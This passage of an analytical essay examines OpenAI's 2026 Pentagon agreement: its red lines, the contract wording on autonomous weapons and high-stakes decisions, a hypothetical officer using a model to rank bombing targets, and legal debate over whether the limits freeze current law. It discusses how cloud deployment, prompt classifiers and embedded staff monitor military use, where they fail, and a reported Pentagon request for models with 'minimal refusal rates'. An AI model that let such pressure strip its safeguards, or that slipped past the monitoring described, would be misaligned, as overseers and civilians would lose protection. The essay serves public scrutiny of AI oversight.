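OpenAI explained the deal the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's name for itself since September 2025. It lists three red lines. The military may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions. Its example of a high-stakes decision is "social credit", in which a state scores its citizens, which is very different from choosing targets.

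OpenAI described four means of enforcing these limits. Its models run only in the cloud (in data centres), never on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI runs its own safety stack, which is the training, filters and monitoring around a model. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI could also terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it.

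### An officer asks for a ranking

The published clause says the Pentagon "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", with two limits. The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and it will not take over "other high-stakes decisions" for which the same rules require a person's approval.

Suppose an officer has a list of twenty buildings that an enemy may be using as command posts. The officer gives a model the intelligence on each building and asks it to rank them by military value and danger to civilians. After reading the ranking, the officer rechecks the evidence for the first four buildings, chooses two and orders crewed aircraft to bomb them.

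The weapons clause does not plainly forbid any of this. The aircraft have pilots, so they are not autonomous weapons. If the officer had used autonomous munitions instead, the model would still not have directed them, because it only ranked the buildings. Even a model that directed them without supervision would break the clause only where some law or policy required human control. OpenAI's public red line omits both the word "independently" and that condition, so it is stricter than the clause meant to enforce it.

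A decision to bomb a building is surely high-stakes, so under the limit on other high-stakes decisions, the model may not take it over where military rules require a person to approve it. That would rule out a system that sent the top-ranked building straight to an aircraft, but not the ranking itself, because the officer made the decision.

The case is less clear when an officer receives two hundred rankings a day and approves the top target in each after a few seconds. That officer has formally approved every strike, and the published clause sets no standard for how carefully anyone must look. The ranking also affects buildings the officer never considers, because few people read as far as number nineteen. If the model misread a report, as a chatbot did with the Chinese ship's cargo, the officer might approve the target without noticing the error.

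The principles OpenAI published in July deal with this more directly than the contract does. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", but systems that automate much of the process, or perform critical parts of it, need "heightened scrutiny". Reviewers should consider how close a system is to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively. Human judgement must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and OpenAI acknowledges that people may defer to a system or lack the time to check it. Of the two officers, probably only the careful one would meet that standard.

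This comes close to answering Carlson's second question, ten months after he asked it. OpenAI accepts that its technology may be part of a decision to kill, provided that a person really makes the decision. In April, Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) had already quoted Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, as saying that AI's effects ranged from easier paperwork to "potentially revolutionizing the targeting cycle". Baker also said that no large language model, including OpenAI's, was foolproof.

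The July principles are looser than the February red lines in one respect, because they contain no outright ban on directing autonomous weapons. They reject systems that find and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but they allow people to exercise judgement in advance by setting the type of target, the area and the time limit. A radar-hunting munition could meet that test. OpenAI says that the February restrictions still apply to its Pentagon work and are consistent with the principles. They are consistent in the sense that a contract can be stricter than the company's general policy. Another government whose contract lacks those restrictions might be allowed more.

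### OpenAI's case for its safeguards

A company may never learn that a customer on a classified network has broken its usage policy. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, made this argument during a public question session on X that weekend. "Usage policies, on their own, are not a guarantee of anything," she wrote, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. She said Anthropic had relied on such policies because its classified models ran with some of their usual safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI planned instead to screen prompts with classifiers, programs that sort requests, and to refuse those that seemed to cross a red line. It might also train the models to resist such requests.

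This is an advantage because a refusal works at the moment of use and does not depend on a military lawyer agreeing with OpenAI about what a phrase means. Keeping the models in the cloud also helps. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a data centre, so a model that runs only there is poorly suited to controlling a weapon that must operate alone. This may not exclude every autonomous weapon, as OpenAI maintains it does, because a weapon with a working link could in principle take its orders from a distant model.

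Neither safeguard does much about the officer's ranking. A headquarters has a good connection, and a classifier that looks for forbidden requests will let a permitted one through. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, so it could have its models decline to rank targets even if the contract allows it. It has not announced that it does this, and its July principles suggest that it would not.

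The Pentagon would probably object, because it has asked for fewer refusals. In September 2026 The Intercept published contract documents obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one of them, an amendment to the 2025 prototype agreement, sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that this was an early draft and that the company had rejected the wording, which was not in the signed contract. The evidence is mixed. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI.

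OpenAI's denial is specific enough that the wording may well have been removed, but what the Pentagon wanted is not in doubt. The trade publication Marketing Edge reported that Altman told staff in March that the military had promised not to make OpenAI override a model that refuses a task. That promise would matter a good deal if it is in the contract, but the report relies on unnamed people and no published clause contains it.

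### What OpenAI can see

In February OpenAI claimed that its cloud arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines. If that is true, Altman could not give the same answer about classified use that he gave Carlson about soldiers using their own accounts, because OpenAI would have classifiers checking the requests and cleared employees close to the people making them.

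Later documents make more modest claims. In a letter to Amnesty International in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "will incorporate" technical guardrails and that embedded staff "will provide oversight", which suggests that some of these measures were not yet in place ten weeks after the deal. The letter says that if OpenAI found a breach, it would work with the Pentagon to correct it, but does not mention ending the contract. The July principles accept that OpenAI's visibility "may appropriately be limited" in very sensitive settings.

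The Pentagon's size also makes oversight difficult. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon has more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff, and that OpenAI had not explained how a team of technical experts could oversee them. Only some of those people use classified networks, and software can screen far more requests than employees can read. But OpenAI can't tell a careful officer from a hurried one by the text of a prompt alone. It would also have to know what the officer did with the answer, which happens outside its systems.

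Cleared employees also cannot repeat most of what they learn. Even if OpenAI finds out how officers use its models, an interviewer who asked Altman Carlson's question again might learn no more than Carlson did.

### If the law changes

The limits in the clause depend on what law and policy require, so it matters whether the clause means the current rules or whatever rules are in force later. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today" and that its limits would still apply if those rules changed. When an X user asked Mulligan whether the Pentagon read the contract that way, she spoke only for OpenAI, replying that "we intended it to mean" the law at the time of signing.

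Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argued that the published wording does not freeze the law. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, and courts ordinarily judge whether an act is lawful by the law in force when it happens. Both limits therefore depend on the rules at the time, and would loosen if the rules did. The clause cites one dated document, the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, but the sentence citing it is about testing and, in their view, describes the directive without promising to keep to it. Contracts that fix the law at the date of signing use an explicit "freezing clause", and the published text has none.

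They support this with a line of Supreme Court cases. In the oldest close parallel, a railway promised an injured couple free travel for life in 1871, Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court held in 1911 that the couple could no longer enforce the promise. In a 1996 case about failed savings banks, the Court read a duty to follow "applicable" rules to include rules adopted later.

The argument from the wording is stronger than the argument from the cases. In the railway case, a new law forbade what the contract required, whereas the fear about OpenAI's contract is that a new rule will permit what the contract was supposed to forbid. Suppliers often forbid things that the law allows, and no future statute is likely to oblige the Pentagon to use OpenAI's model in a weapon. So OpenAI could have protected its red line by writing it into the contract without reference to law or policy,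 but the published clause does not do this.

The Pentagon can also change the limits without Congress by rewriting its own directive, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI observed. Bullock thought OpenAI had done better on surveillance, where the contract seemed to tie the Pentagon to current readings of the law, but he cautioned that nobody could be sure without the full text. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, endorsed the sceptical reading and commented on a draft of Howard and Versweyveld's article. Carson also co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the article's legal point does not depend on his support.

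OpenAI does not appear to have published a legal reply. Boaz Barak, who works on safety there, replied on practical grounds that technology companies will always be somewhat at the mercy of how the Pentagon interprets a contract, and that people at Anthropic had expected too much from contract terms. This is a good reason to want technical safeguards, but in making the argument Barak conceded much of what the critics had said about the contract.

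The contract's full text might settle some of this, but OpenAI says that government rules prevent it from publishing a contract for a classified system. Mulligan told one questioner that she was not obliged to share the language. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the 400 or more pages The Intercept obtained include a contract for OpenAI's classified deployment, but that many of the pages are heavily redacted.

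OpenAI has announced one change to the agreement, the addition on 2 March of two sentences about surveillance. They bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The wording on weapons and high-stakes decisions did not change, and neither did the officer's position.

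No later change to that wording had become public by early December 2026. The War Department has since listed OpenAI among eight companies whose models it will run on classified networks "for lawful operational use", partly to help with "warfighter decision-making". "Lawful operational use" is as broad as the phrase in OpenAI's contract. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still quoted the three restrictions as OpenAI had restated them in July.

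### From "I don't know" to "not our decision"

Altman told employees on 3 March that operational decisions were not theirs to make, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, a syndicated Bloomberg report based on one unnamed source. He reportedly added that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI about where its technology worked well but did not want the company's opinion on whether a particular military action was a good idea.

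Altman publicly defended the deal but apologised for its timing. He said that it "was definitely rushed" and later that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He said he had hurried because he wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry. He defended the substance of the deal by arguing that elected leaders should hold the power, and said he was terrified of a world in which AI companies acted as if they had more power than the government. He repeated this to the journalist Laurie Segall in his first major interview after the deal. Segall said in Katie Couric Media's *Inside Sam Altman’s Revealing New Interview* that he admitted he had "miscalibrated" the public's mistrust but stood by the decision.

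Some of his employees disagreed. In the week before the deal, many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had accepted "all lawful purposes" and added "window dressing". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware work, resigned, citing surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns over concerns about 'surveillance of Americans'*. The protests were mostly about spying and weapons that fire on their own. Protesters said little about officers who ask a chatbot for advice and then give the order to kill, which Altman had told Carlson was probably already happening.

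In the September 2025 interview, Altman said he did not know what soldiers asked, but by March 2026 he was saying that OpenAI did not get to decide what the military did with the answers. The later position is stronger because it would hold even if he knew about every request. It also comes much closer to answering Carlson's first question, whether he would allow governments to use the technology to kill people. Evidently he would, if the use is lawful and within the red lines.

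But it does not cover everything Carlson asked about. In its contract, OpenAI kept control of how a model should respond when someone asks it to rank buildings for bombing, which, unlike whether to bomb one, is not an operational decision.

Since June 2026, Sarah Yager, OpenAI's first human rights and responsible deployment lead, has been partly responsible for shaping those responses. She has 30 years' experience in the field. The job advertisement, *Human Rights & Responsible Deployment Lead (National Security)*, placed the post in OpenAI's government unit. *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yager had worried the job might be a branding exercise but took it after talking to employees. At a conference in New York in October, she said that what the military might do with AI in targeting "keeps me up at night".

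She was more definite about the models. She had brought in international experts to type in prompts about "really high stakes engagements" and test whether the models responded properly on matters such as the laws of war. Engineers then adjusted the models based on the answers. Yager said that nobody had done this before. OpenAI does not seem to have published the prompts or the results, so outsiders cannot judge how much the models improved, or whether the changes reached the versions on classified networks. If the changes did reach them, the officer with twenty buildings might get a ranking with the one beside a hospital flagged, along with an explanation of what the law requires before anyone attacks it.
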